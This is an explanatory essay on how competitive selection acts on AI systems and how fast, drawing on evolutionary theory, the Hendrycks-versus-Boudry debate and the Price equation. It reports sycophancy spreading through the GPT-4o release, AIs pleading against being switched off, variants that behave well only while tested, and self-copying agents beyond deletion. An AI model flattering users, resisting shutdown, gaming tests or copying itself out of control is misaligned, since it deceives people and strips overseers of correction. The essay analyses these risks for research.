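# Where competitive selection among AI systems operates, and how fast

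## What selection among AI systems means and where it can happen

Selection among AI systems is a change in how common a trait is, caused by people or programs copying, keeping or using systems that have the trait more than systems that lack it. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, but it also applies to software because it requires only things that differ, pass on their differences (with or without genes) and multiply at different rates. Nobody has to intend the result. A company may choose a product for its speed and also get a behavior that nobody was looking for.

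A model is a program that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What it has learned is stored in its weights (or parameters), often billions of numbers, which a developer can save and copy like any other file. Some developers keep that file on their own servers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular use. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before its task. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act over many steps, for example by running code or browsing the web, often with a file of notes as its memory.

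### One trait, three routes

Sycophancy, for example, is a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them even when correcting them would serve them better. It can become more common in three ways.

A developer can carry users' preferences into a model's next release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged on impulsive actions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained on. It then tried the new version on a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

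Customers can also favour flattering AIs. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering one got 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants rated a more flattering version of a chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary version.

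These results are more consistent than they seem. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot already leaned towards the user, so their participants were judging one that leaned further. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested changes in both directions. Users were less satisfied with a version instructed to put accuracy first than with the ordinary model, and no more satisfied with two versions instructed to flatter. Customers therefore seem to penalise a model for flattering less than usual but not to reward it for flattering more. Such selection would maintain the current level of flattery instead of increasing it. That matches what Conlon and Schwardmann found when they sent the same messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favoured the user's initial leaning, and there was no significant trend after 2024.

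The remaining route is selection among agents that are copied while they work. In a hypothetical case, a firm runs a few hundred customer-service agents, each with its own notes, and a program makes new copies of whichever agents have the best customer ratings that day. One agent's notes say to agree first and correct later. That agent gets good ratings, and by the next morning forty agents have the same note, which no employee has read. Some real systems use a similar loop. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own programs, test each new version and build the next round on the edits that worked. They also prove, for a mathematical model of such a search, that if the evaluation has the wrong target, trying more variants only produces the wrong behaviour sooner.

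### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Unequal copying: different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population changes as long as all three conditions hold. The evolutionary biologist Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes, and by the same reasoning through copying a file. He also did not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still becomes the more common one.

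Whether one variant is copied faster than another depends heavily on the surroundings. Lewontin cites test-tube experiments on RNA in which a mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 when the mixture contained a certain inhibitor. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. Similarly, flattery probably gives an AI system an advantage where people rate its answers, but not where an automatic test checks whether its code runs.

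Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the conditions to AI and interpreted inheritance so broadly that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. This is true, but it means almost every AI system meets the condition. It is more useful to ask whether a particular trait survives a particular kind of copying, and the answer differs between the five things that can carry a trait from one AI system to another. The times below are orders of magnitude, and all are rough estimates except the interval between GPT-4o updates, which comes from a developer's own account.

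| Carrier | What passes on | Who or what starts a copy | Length of one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of parameters | The developer, at a release; anyone, if the weights are open | Two to three months between major GPT-4o updates |
| Fine-tuned derivative | The parent's weights, with changes | A company, researcher or hobbyist | Days to months |
| System prompt | A text | The business that runs the model, or a program that edits prompts | Minutes to weeks |
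| Agent's memory | Notes, lessons, stored results | The agent, or the program that runs it | Minutes to hours |
| Agent's code | The program around the model, with its tools | A program that tests edits and keeps the better ones | Minutes to days |

Model weights most clearly meet the conditions for selection. Rival models differ, their files can be copied exactly, and copying is about as unequal as it can be, because a developer choosing among candidates releases only one, to all users. Inheritance from one release to the next is less exact, since each GPT-4o update involved further training of an existing model.

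A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's parameters, so models form family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. One family, descended from IBM's granite-3.1, had 147 members over five generations. Copying within it was unequal, as only two of the original model's eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own. There was also evidence of inheritance, since models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. However, the traits compared were things like licence, language and task, and descriptions on a web page can't show whether a habit such as flattery survives fine-tuning.

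Differences in system prompts can produce very large differences in behavior. Naveed and Fain used one model and changed only its instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was 81.9% under the accuracy-first prompt, 59.6% with no special prompt and 8.7% under the most flattering prompt. Prompts can also be inherited exactly, because text copies perfectly, and they spread when businesses keep or share the wording that seems to work.

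Inheritance fails most often when the carrier is memory. Agents accumulate different notes because they have done different jobs, but if no other agent loads those notes, they disappear when the agent does. Shared memory lets other agents inherit them. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to Lo and Zhao, the agents shared intermediate findings, built on the promising ones, and reached a solution in about 88 hours. Findings and approaches multiplied in that run, and a habit of work could spread the same way.

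Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine are designed so that an agent's code meets all three conditions for selection. Edits make the code vary, saving the program lets later versions inherit those edits, and test scores determine which versions have descendants.

The smaller carriers can be copied in seconds, but finding out which variant did better takes longer. Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and selection could keep up with that only if something evaluated the results equally fast. Programs that spread by themselves are an exception. Nothing has to evaluate them, so the speed of copying determines the speed of selection.

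### Why training is not selection

Training is easy to confuse with selection because both change behaviour. Gradient descent, the standard training method, alters a single model. It scores the model's output, calculates the small adjustment to each weight that would improve the score, makes those adjustments and repeats. Selection changes which of several models remain in use, so it can change the overall behaviour of AI systems without altering any model.

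Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, drew this distinction for theories of history in general. The stars evolve because every star goes through the same stages of life. A species evolves in Darwin's sense because the proportions of different types shift, even if no individual changes. Training is the kind of change that stars undergo, since it transforms the individual system.

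In the GPT-4o case, training made the model more flattering because users' ratings weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check, and selection spread the flattery when OpenAI replaced the old version with the new one. A developer can respond by changing either what the model trains on or the test it must pass before release. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding checks for sycophancy to its release process, which is a change to the selection step.

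A trend across many models is weak evidence of selection, because a trait can become common even when no variant has more offspring than another. This can happen through transmission bias, where the copying process itself tends to change a trait in one direction. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. We would expect this if most people who fine-tune models push them in the same direction, for example towards English-only use, rather than changing them at random.

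A rival view is that gradient descent is itself a kind of selection. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes training as a process that amplifies useful patterns of weights inside a network and shrinks the rest. Lewontin's scheme allows this, since it applies at any level where its conditions hold, down to molecules. But the competitors here are patterns within one network. There is still only one model, and we can't infer from this kind of selection which models people will copy.

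### Why identical copies do not compete

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people a week used ChatGPT in spring 2025. Serving that many people takes many running copies of a model. Selection cannot favor the most pleasing copies, because they all have the same weights and instructions and no memory. If one copy happened to please its user and the company made a thousand more from it, the new copies would be the same as all the others, and flattery would be exactly as common as before.

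Their answers differ because of chance and because users ask different things, but these differences are not inherited. Levins and Lewontin give a similar example from fruit flies. A fly usually has different numbers of large hairs on its left and right sides, even though both sides have the same genes and grew in the same surroundings. Random events in the cells cause the difference, so breeding from flies with more hairs on the left would not make that trait more common in their offspring.

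Identical weights protect against selection less than they seem to. If each copy has its own memory, or each business writes its own system prompt, the copies differ in ways that can be passed on, even though their weights are the same. Anyone who checks only the weights will miss these differences.

### What to ask of any case

Four questions sort out most cases, and the order matters because each answer narrows the next.

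1. What is copied? It may be less than the thing people judge. Customers rate a whole agent, an "interactor" in the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, while the part that passes on may be one paragraph of its prompt. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and fine-tuned parts. Without such records this question can be very hard to answer. If nothing that differs passes on, there is no selection and the other three questions lapse.

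2. Who chooses? It could be a developer's release team, a customer, a program with a test score, or nobody, if the system spreads by its own success. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call the cases where people set the criteria and control the copying breeder scenarios, and those where success in an open environment decides ecosystem scenarios; whether market choice counts as natural selection is in dispute, but the conditions can hold either way.

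3. How fast? The length of a round matters, and so does how much more often the favoured variant gets copied in each one. A weak preference that acts every hour can outpace a strong one that acts twice a year.

4. How fast can people undo it? OpenAI began releasing the flattering GPT-4o on a Thursday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. That makes roughly five days, against two to three months between major updates. It could move that quickly because it controlled the copies in ChatGPT. Had it published the weights, it could have withdrawn its own copy and asked everyone else to delete theirs.

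## Deciding who does the selecting

A herd can meet Lewontin's conditions whether a farmer breeds from the calmest bulls or a hard winter kills the thinnest cattle, but the resulting herds will differ. The conditions determine only whether a population will change, so to predict which traits will spread, we also need to know who or what determines which members get copied. For AI systems, this is the main point in dispute. Some writers think competition determines it, whatever the people at AI companies would prefer, while others think people decide, much as breeders do.

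### Competition as the selector

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

An AI is "selfish" here if its behaviour helps to spread its own information, such as its code or design, at people's expense, whatever its motives. This very wide definition includes an AI that automates a job and leaves somebody unemployed, and one that makes people reluctant to switch it off by pleading with them.

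The pressure comes from rivalry between firms and between armies. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agents not to get caught. The competitor's agents can do everything the law-abiding ones can, plus some profitable things they can't, so other firms have a reason to copy the competitor. Supervision also weakens, because checking an agent's work costs money and managers do less of it as months pass without a mistake. An AI that a company has built its daily operations around will outlast one that is easy to remove. War could make these problems worse. Hendrycks imagines leaders who might rationally accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons because they see certain defeat if they hold back and the enemy does not.

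Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition has already been eroding safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Systems that learn from data replaced such programs because they performed better, even though their own developers can't fully explain them.

Hendrycks also expects selection to be fast, because it depends on the number of generations, not years. Several AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations would mean one every 42 minutes, and a billion one every two and a half seconds. At the pace of major GPT-4o updates, the same period would hold only 320 to 480 generations. Hendrycks's arguments for strong selection and for fast generations are about different processes. The fast figures apply to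 a future in which AIs edit their own code or build their successors, while the evidence about competition comes from the slow process in which companies decide what to develop.

### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" midway. They argue that selection applies to AI under the minimal definition, but that the conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection, where nobody with foresight is choosing.

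To separate the two, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces". Godfrey-Smith places each population along several dimensions rather than sorting processes into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. These dimensions include how faithfully traits are passed on, whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck, and whether small changes tend to have small effects. Populations near the Darwinian end of every dimension are paradigm cases of natural selection. Others are marginal, such as empires, which grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce.

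AI development differs in several ways from the standard case of evolution by natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so lines of descent merge as well as branch. New systems often come from large redesigns. Most importantly, people who partly understand the technology choose which changes to try and which results to keep.

Selection among current AI systems resembles domestication, which biologists usually define by human control of reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed as they like are called feral. Current AIs are domesticated in this sense, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Selfishness can be a severe handicap under domestication. Owners kill dogs that attack people, or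 stop them from breeding, and many breeds are meek as a result.

Boudry and Friederich are clear that the argument doesn't show that domesticated AIs will be safe. Some breeders deliberately produced vicious dogs, and an army that selected AIs for lethality would likewise produce a domesticated but very dangerous population.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. An appendix to the 2023 paper argues that people under competitive pressure have little real choice, so a company that picks the most competitive AI is only doing what competition forces it to do. Boudry and Friederich counter that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards and accidents are expensive. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

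I think the aviation case shows that competition can reward safety, but this depends on customers disliking the harm, as passengers dislike crashes. Flattery is different, since just over half of the people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the AI that flattered them.

Boudry and Friederich also expect, as Hendrycks does, that AIs would become selfish if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations.

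### What machine learning keeps

Another objection is that selection acts on different things in AI than in animals. Drexler points out in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that every animal descends from an unbroken chain of organisms that stayed alive long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies all its other abilities. Machine learning instead keeps the parameters, architectures (the layouts of networks) and training procedures that do well on a task, and whole systems do not have to survive anything. If a chatbot gives a good answer and the user closes it, the weights remain in use whether or not the program tried to stay open.

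OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o partly because trial users liked it, so pleasing but untrue answers could help that version spread. Boudry therefore goes too far in *What Does AI Want?* by concluding that a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives people.

Drexler's point is stronger when applied to self-preservation, as long as staying switched on doesn't affect what gets copied. Sometimes it does. A company may keep an AI because removing it would be too disruptive, as Hendrycks suggests. An even clearer case is an agent that can share its notes only while running, because a note that kept the agent running longer would also reach more agents.

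### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), where Müller and colleagues, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warned about "evolvable AI". These are AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They consider AI's ability to evolve towards greater complexity a more important milestone than human-level intelligence.

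The breeder scenario corresponds closely to domestication, and the ecosystem scenario to going feral. An example of the breeder scenario is a program that writes many system prompts, scores them on a test that people chose, and builds new prompts from the best ones. An example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. No one sets a goal for these programs. Worlds of this kind have produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, though only inside closed computer systems.

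The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. Müller and colleagues think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem, but Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still choose the coding tests that determine which of its agents have descendants.

Both sides expect AI to evolve partly by design but draw opposite conclusions. Boudry and Friederich think design makes the process less Darwinian and selfishness less likely. Müller and colleagues worry that design makes the process faster. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of their work, an evolvable AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself deliberately, without waiting for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes one way this might happen, in which a language model predicts which abilities it needs in order to spread, then finds and adds the code for them.

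The disagreement is partly about whose foresight guides selection. Foresight is reassuring when it belongs to people who can reject the result. But Boudry and Friederich themselves expect very advanced AIs to plan their own evolution, which would then be neither blind nor directed by people.

Boudry put a shorter version of these arguments in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. They concede that evolution did not cause this, but they think it could make an ecosystem possible. They also want policy to assume the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that excessive caution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels and caused deaths from air pollution. This part of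 the exchange is about how urgent the problem is, while other parts bear more directly on which traits would spread.

### Many independent selectors

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich's picture assumes central control. Users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions of open-weight models succeed. They think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Selection also continues after release. A developer may favour docile models, but a platform may then favour models that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour models that are good at attacks.

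Boudry answers that domestication never had a central plan. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops through separate and often unconscious choices. People want different things, so having many selectors should make it less likely that all AIs converge on one selfish type, just as dog breeders produced very different dogs.

Boudry is right that many human choices do not add up to blind selection. If a platform adopts a model because it holds people's attention, someone wanted that. But whether the choosers favour different traits is an empirical question, and at least one result suggests that they may not. Conlon and Schwardmann found the same bias towards the user in every company's models. Similar training may explain this better than selection does, but the finding shows that separate companies can end up with the same unwanted trait.

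A variant is also harder to eliminate when more people do the selecting. Suppose 1,000 people independently decide whether to keep a harmful version of an open-weight model, and each has a 99% chance of deleting it. On average ten copies survive, and the chance that all 1,000 people delete it is about 1 in 23,000. Even if most selectors are careful enough to keep a trait rare, a few careless ones can keep it in existence. Boudry's comparison with breeders is therefore the better guide to which traits will spread, but the comparison with ecology is better for judging whether anyone can eliminate them.

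### Ability and control

Müller and colleagues also think farm animals are a misleading comparison for AI. Breeders selected them for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect how easy they are to control. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, and human control depends on people having more of it than the AIs do.

The claim about animals is only partly true, since breeders selected many dogs for obedience, though no breeder was trying to produce a dog more intelligent than its owner.

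Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer. Programmers have spent decades making chess programs stronger, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is good evidence that ability alone does not produce a desire to escape, but weaker evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves. Boudry and Friederich also note that chess programs have no conception of what they are or how people trained them. They expect developers to build systems that do have this "situational awareness", because such systems will be more powerful.

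Even an AI with no desire to escape could become harder to control as it became more able. If an agent writes a program too intricate for anyone to review, its manager can either use the program without understanding it or give up the benefit. A competitor who uses such a program may gain an advantage. Müller and colleagues call this a trade-off between utility and controllability. Ability and difficulty of checking would then be correlated, so selection for one would also increase the other. The argument depends heavily on how closely the two are linked, but neither side offers a measurement of this.

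### Judging by behaviour

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even human breeders of AI could go wrong, because they will have to judge complex systems "phenotypically", by the systems' behavior rather than their inner workings. Such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Boudry concedes this, but points out that breeders worked that way for thousands of years. They knew nothing about genes and chose the animals they liked. This sometimes went wrong, as with the potato varieties Boudry and Friederich mention, which turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

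Rare failures are a bigger problem when an AI is copied quickly and widely. If an AI fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing the failure. Once the AI is doing ten million tasks a day, the failure happens about ten times a day. A new potato variety had to spread from field to field, which gave people more time to notice problems.

Tests can also change which kinds of flaw remain. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants of an AI are harmful, and that 95 of these misbehave openly while five behave well whenever someone is testing them. A test that catches 90 of the open ones leaves 910 variants, ten of them harmful. This cuts the harmful share from 10% to about 1%, but half of the remaining harmful variants now behave well during tests, up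 from one in twenty. Repeating the test would leave almost no other harmful variants.

Boudry and Friederich object that an AI that hides its selfish motives must already have them, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. That is correct, but a test can still miss a harmful variant that has no motives, if the variant misbehaves only in conditions the test leaves out. Their stronger objection is that natural selection could build up selfishness only if slightly more selfish AIs succeeded over many generations without their designers noticing and responding. In the example above, there were five hidden variants both before and after the test, and their number would grow only if they also had some advantage in being copied.

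Boudry believes that developers respond to apparent deception by retraining the model, and cites Will Rinehart's argument that models have scored better over time on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend. The better scores are encouraging, but on their own they don't show whether models have improved or have only become better at passing the tests.

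### Three questions about the next copy

Rana and Singh argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They would check five properties of a system:

- whether it can start new copies
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist
- whether it can change them
- whether ratings, sales, survival or something else rewards some versions over others
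- whether it has access to things like browsers, cloud computers or robots

These properties help show whether selection can happen, but are less useful for showing whether anyone can steer it. For a given trait, it helps to ask who could refuse the next copy, whether they can see the trait, and whether they want it gone. If nobody can refuse, the case is an ecosystem. If somebody can refuse but cannot see the trait, their choices will not reliably remove it, and if they see it and like it, they will help it spread.

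The GPT-4o release of April 2025 is a breeder case with one selector, OpenAI, which could have withheld the new version from all ChatGPT users. Before the launch, OpenAI was only vaguely aware of the model's flattery and had favourable user reactions as evidence. Within days, it saw the problem clearly and wanted to remove it. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to show that early signs can be misleading because a system adapting to the wrong target keeps improving on the measure its evaluators use. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but it may be slow.

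Suppose many platforms do the selecting, and someone has fine-tuned an open-weight companion chatbot to keep lonely people talking. Each platform could refuse to run the chatbot, and each can see this trait in the number of minutes users spend in the app. But those minutes bring in money, so many platforms want more of the trait. Better monitoring would not help much. Regulation or legal liability might, as in aviation, by making the trait costly to the people who choose it.

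Tierra is an ecosystem of programs that copy themselves without anyone's approval, and the ones that copy faster leave more descendants. A researcher can read every program, but their opinion of the parasites doesn't affect what gets copied unless they intervene. They can switch off the whole computer. Nobody could do that to an AI agent that was copying itself across machines owned by thousands of people. Each owner could delete only the copies they found on their own machine, while the others kept multiplying.

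## Measuring how fast selection acts

Two platforms may both favour chatbots that hold people's attention, but the trait could become dominant within days on one and take years on the other. Before measuring that speed, we need to check that selection caused the change, because otherwise the measurement can't be used to predict how fast selection will act.

### The Price equation

Biologists separate selection from other causes of change with a formula that George Price, a chemist who moved into evolutionary theory, published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

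Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of a trait in one parent, such as the percentage of an agent's replies that flatter the customer. Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z. The parent's relative fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number per parent. Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its copies.

The average changes partly because some parents leave more copies than others, and partly because copies differ from their parents. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average difference between copies and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of copies. Transmission bias moves this term away from zero.

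The proof is short. The average of z among the copies is E(w(z + Δz)), since each parent contributes in proportion to w. Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

Suppose a firm has four customer-service agents and replaces them all overnight with copies, using a language model to reword each agent's notes.

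| Agent | Flattering replies | Copies made | Flattering replies in a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 17%, had the firm made one |
| B | 20% | 1 | 26% |
| C | 30% | 1 | 34% |
| D | 40% | 2 | 43% |

The average rises 11.5 points, from 25% to 36.5%. If the copies had been exact, the new agents would have scored 20%, 30%, 40% and 40%, averaging 32.5%, so selection accounts for 7.5 points. Rewording added six points to B's copy, four to C's and three to each of D's two copies. That adds 16 points across four agents, an average of 4, so transmission accounts for the other 4 points.

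Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. Here the variance is 125 and the slope is 0.06 copies per percentage point of flattery, so the product is again 7.5. If all four agents had flattered in 25% of their replies, the variance and the selection term would both have been zero, however much customers enjoyed flattery.

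Real populations are seldom replaced all at once. When some agents survive into the next round, each survivor counts as one of its own offspring, following the convention in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*.

In practice, the equation is a way of accounting for a change that has already happened. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts the label "mathematical tautology", in the sense that the equation rewrites the total change in an equivalent form, and acknowledges that in its most abstract form it can't follow a population through several rounds. Some critics think the equation is empty, and compare it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know, and that the equation is useful as a definition of selection,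 not as a forecast. Using it also requires a record of which copy came from which parent. A firm that knew only the two averages, 25% and 36.5%, could not divide the 11.5 points between selection and rewording.

### Time to a majority

Projecting forward takes an extra assumption, that the favoured variant keeps the same advantage in every generation. Suppose its rivals multiply R-fold per generation and the variant multiplies R(1 + s)-fold. Its odds, meaning the ratio of its numbers to its rivals' numbers, then grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation, whatever R is. If its share starts at p₀, its share p after t generations is given by

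p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × (1 + s)^t

The same formula appears in *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution*, a study of two strains of bacteria competing inside cultured fruit-fly cells.

A variant that leaves 1 + s times as many copies as its rivals each generation takes ln 99 / ln(1 + s) generations to grow from a 1% share to 50%, because its odds must rise 99-fold, from 1:99 to 1:1. That is about 48 generations at s = 0.1 and about 7 at s = 1.

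| Generation time | From 1% to 50% at s = 0.1 | From 1% to 50% at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 12 years | 20 months |
| One week | 11 months | Under 7 weeks |
| One hour | 2 days | Under 7 hours |

Few preferences in the AI market will stay constant for the full 12 years, so weak selection over three-month generations probably has little effect before conditions change.

Much of the rise is also hard to see. At s = 0.1, the variant spends 25 of its 48 generations getting from 1% to 10%. Starting from one copy in 10,000 instead of one in 100 doubles the total, to about 97 generations.

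One can measure s in a real population by plotting the logarithm of the variant's odds against time. A constant advantage gives a straight line with a slope of ln(1 + s) per generation. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* (Gill, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that tracks coronavirus variants this way, with time measured in days instead of generations. At a slope of 0.1 per day, a variant goes from 10% to 90% in 44 days.

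If the line bends, the advantage is changing. The population may have become crowded, or the variant's advantage may depend on how common it is. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) discusses both possibilities. Flattery, for example, might stop winning customers once every rival product flatters too.

Chevin's main complaint is about units. An advantage per hour and an advantage per day can be compared only after multiplying each by the generation time, but many biologists had instead divided one growth rate by another. Suppose ordinary agents double every hour and a variant's growth rate is 10% higher. While the ordinary agents double, the variant multiplies 2.14-fold, so the ratio of variant to ordinary agents rises by only about 7%. The variant then takes 66 doublings of the ordinary agents to go from 1% of the population to a majority. Dividing the growth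 rates would give s = 0.1 and a mistaken estimate of 48 doublings.

### Growth in numbers

A harmful variant can multiply quickly without any selection in its favour. Suppose a firm's flattering agents increase from 100 to 1,000 while its other agents increase from 900 to 19,000. The flattering agents have multiplied tenfold, but their share has halved, from 10% to 5%. When two types grow exponentially without affecting each other, the selection advantage per unit of time is the difference between their growth rates, as *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* sets out for competing cell lines. For the flattering agents, this difference is negative because the other agents grew faster.

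The thousand flattering agents still mislead more customers than the hundred did, but the firm's method of choosing which agents to copy is not to blame, because it already selects against flattery. A firm that is cutting its agents could make the opposite mistake. If the flattering agents decline more slowly than the rest, selection is favouring flattery even though their number is falling.

### Chance in small populations

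Suppose 20 agents start with 20 different notes, and a program keeps replacing one random agent with an exact copy of another. Eventually all 20 agents will have the same note through what biologists call drift, even though no note was better than any other.

Whether drift or selection has more influence depends on s and on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift equally fast. According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, drift dominates when the product of the two is less than 1, and selection dominates when it is more. The threshold is s = 0.05 for an effective size of 20 and s = 0.0001 for an effective size of 10,000.

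A population's effective size can be far below its head count, and *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* makes this point about simulated parasites. If a firm has 10,000 agents but makes every new copy from the best five, luck matters almost as much as it would in a population of five. If one of those five has an unusual habit that did not help its ratings, a fifth of the next generation may have it too.

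A rising share is therefore weak evidence of selection, especially when people notice a variant only because it has risen. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* illustrates this with simulated mutants that had no advantage and still reached 10% of the population. In a population of 100, a single new variant with no advantage has roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting that far. At that rate, a company tracking 50 prompt changes that give no advantage should expect about five of them to look like successes.

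Statistical tests can help tell selection from drift when there is only one history to study. The Frequency Increment Test, for example, checks whether a variant's share changes too consistently to be chance. Researchers have applied it to English verbs with competing regular and irregular past tenses. According to *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023), the test becomes unreliable when the changes in share do not follow a bell curve, and its results can depend on the length of the time periods into which researchers divide the data. Running the same population several times is a better way to avoid mistaking drift for selection, because selection keeps pushing the population in the same direction, while the direction of drift usually varies between runs.

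### Transmission bias and neutral controls

Repeating runs does not distinguish selection from transmission bias, because both push every run the same way. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* gives the example of songs that become simpler and easier to remember with each generation of singers. Singers may pass on simple songs more often, which is selection, or each singer may simplify a song a little while learning it, which is transmission bias. The second process would make songs simpler even if singers passed on all of them equally often. Biologists can usually ignore transmission bias because genes are copied so faithfully.

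Language models are more like the singers. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts down chains of 50 steps, with a model rewriting the previous step's output each time. There was no selection between texts, yet rude or disrespectful language quickly dropped to almost nothing from a wide range of starting levels. The pull towards such end states, which the researchers call attractors, was weakest when the model was told to rephrase the text, stronger when it was told to take inspiration from it, and strongest when it was told to continue it.

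Transmission bias estimated from one round of copying can be a poor guide to where a chain will end. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's.

A similar effect occurs with programs. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked language models to mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. They counted distinct "skeletons", meaning a program's structure without its interchangeable details. In 87% of 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 skeletons, so over 93% of its changes in those chains returned to a structure that had already appeared. Replacing parts at random, without a language model, produced about 143 skeletons per chain in the same small programming language.

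The bias varied widely with the wording of the prompt. The instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons, and a request for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. The bias also varied between models, from a single skeleton to 225, though Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per prompt. So researchers who want to subtract a language model's transmission bias have to measure it for the model and instruction they are studying, rather than use a standard value.

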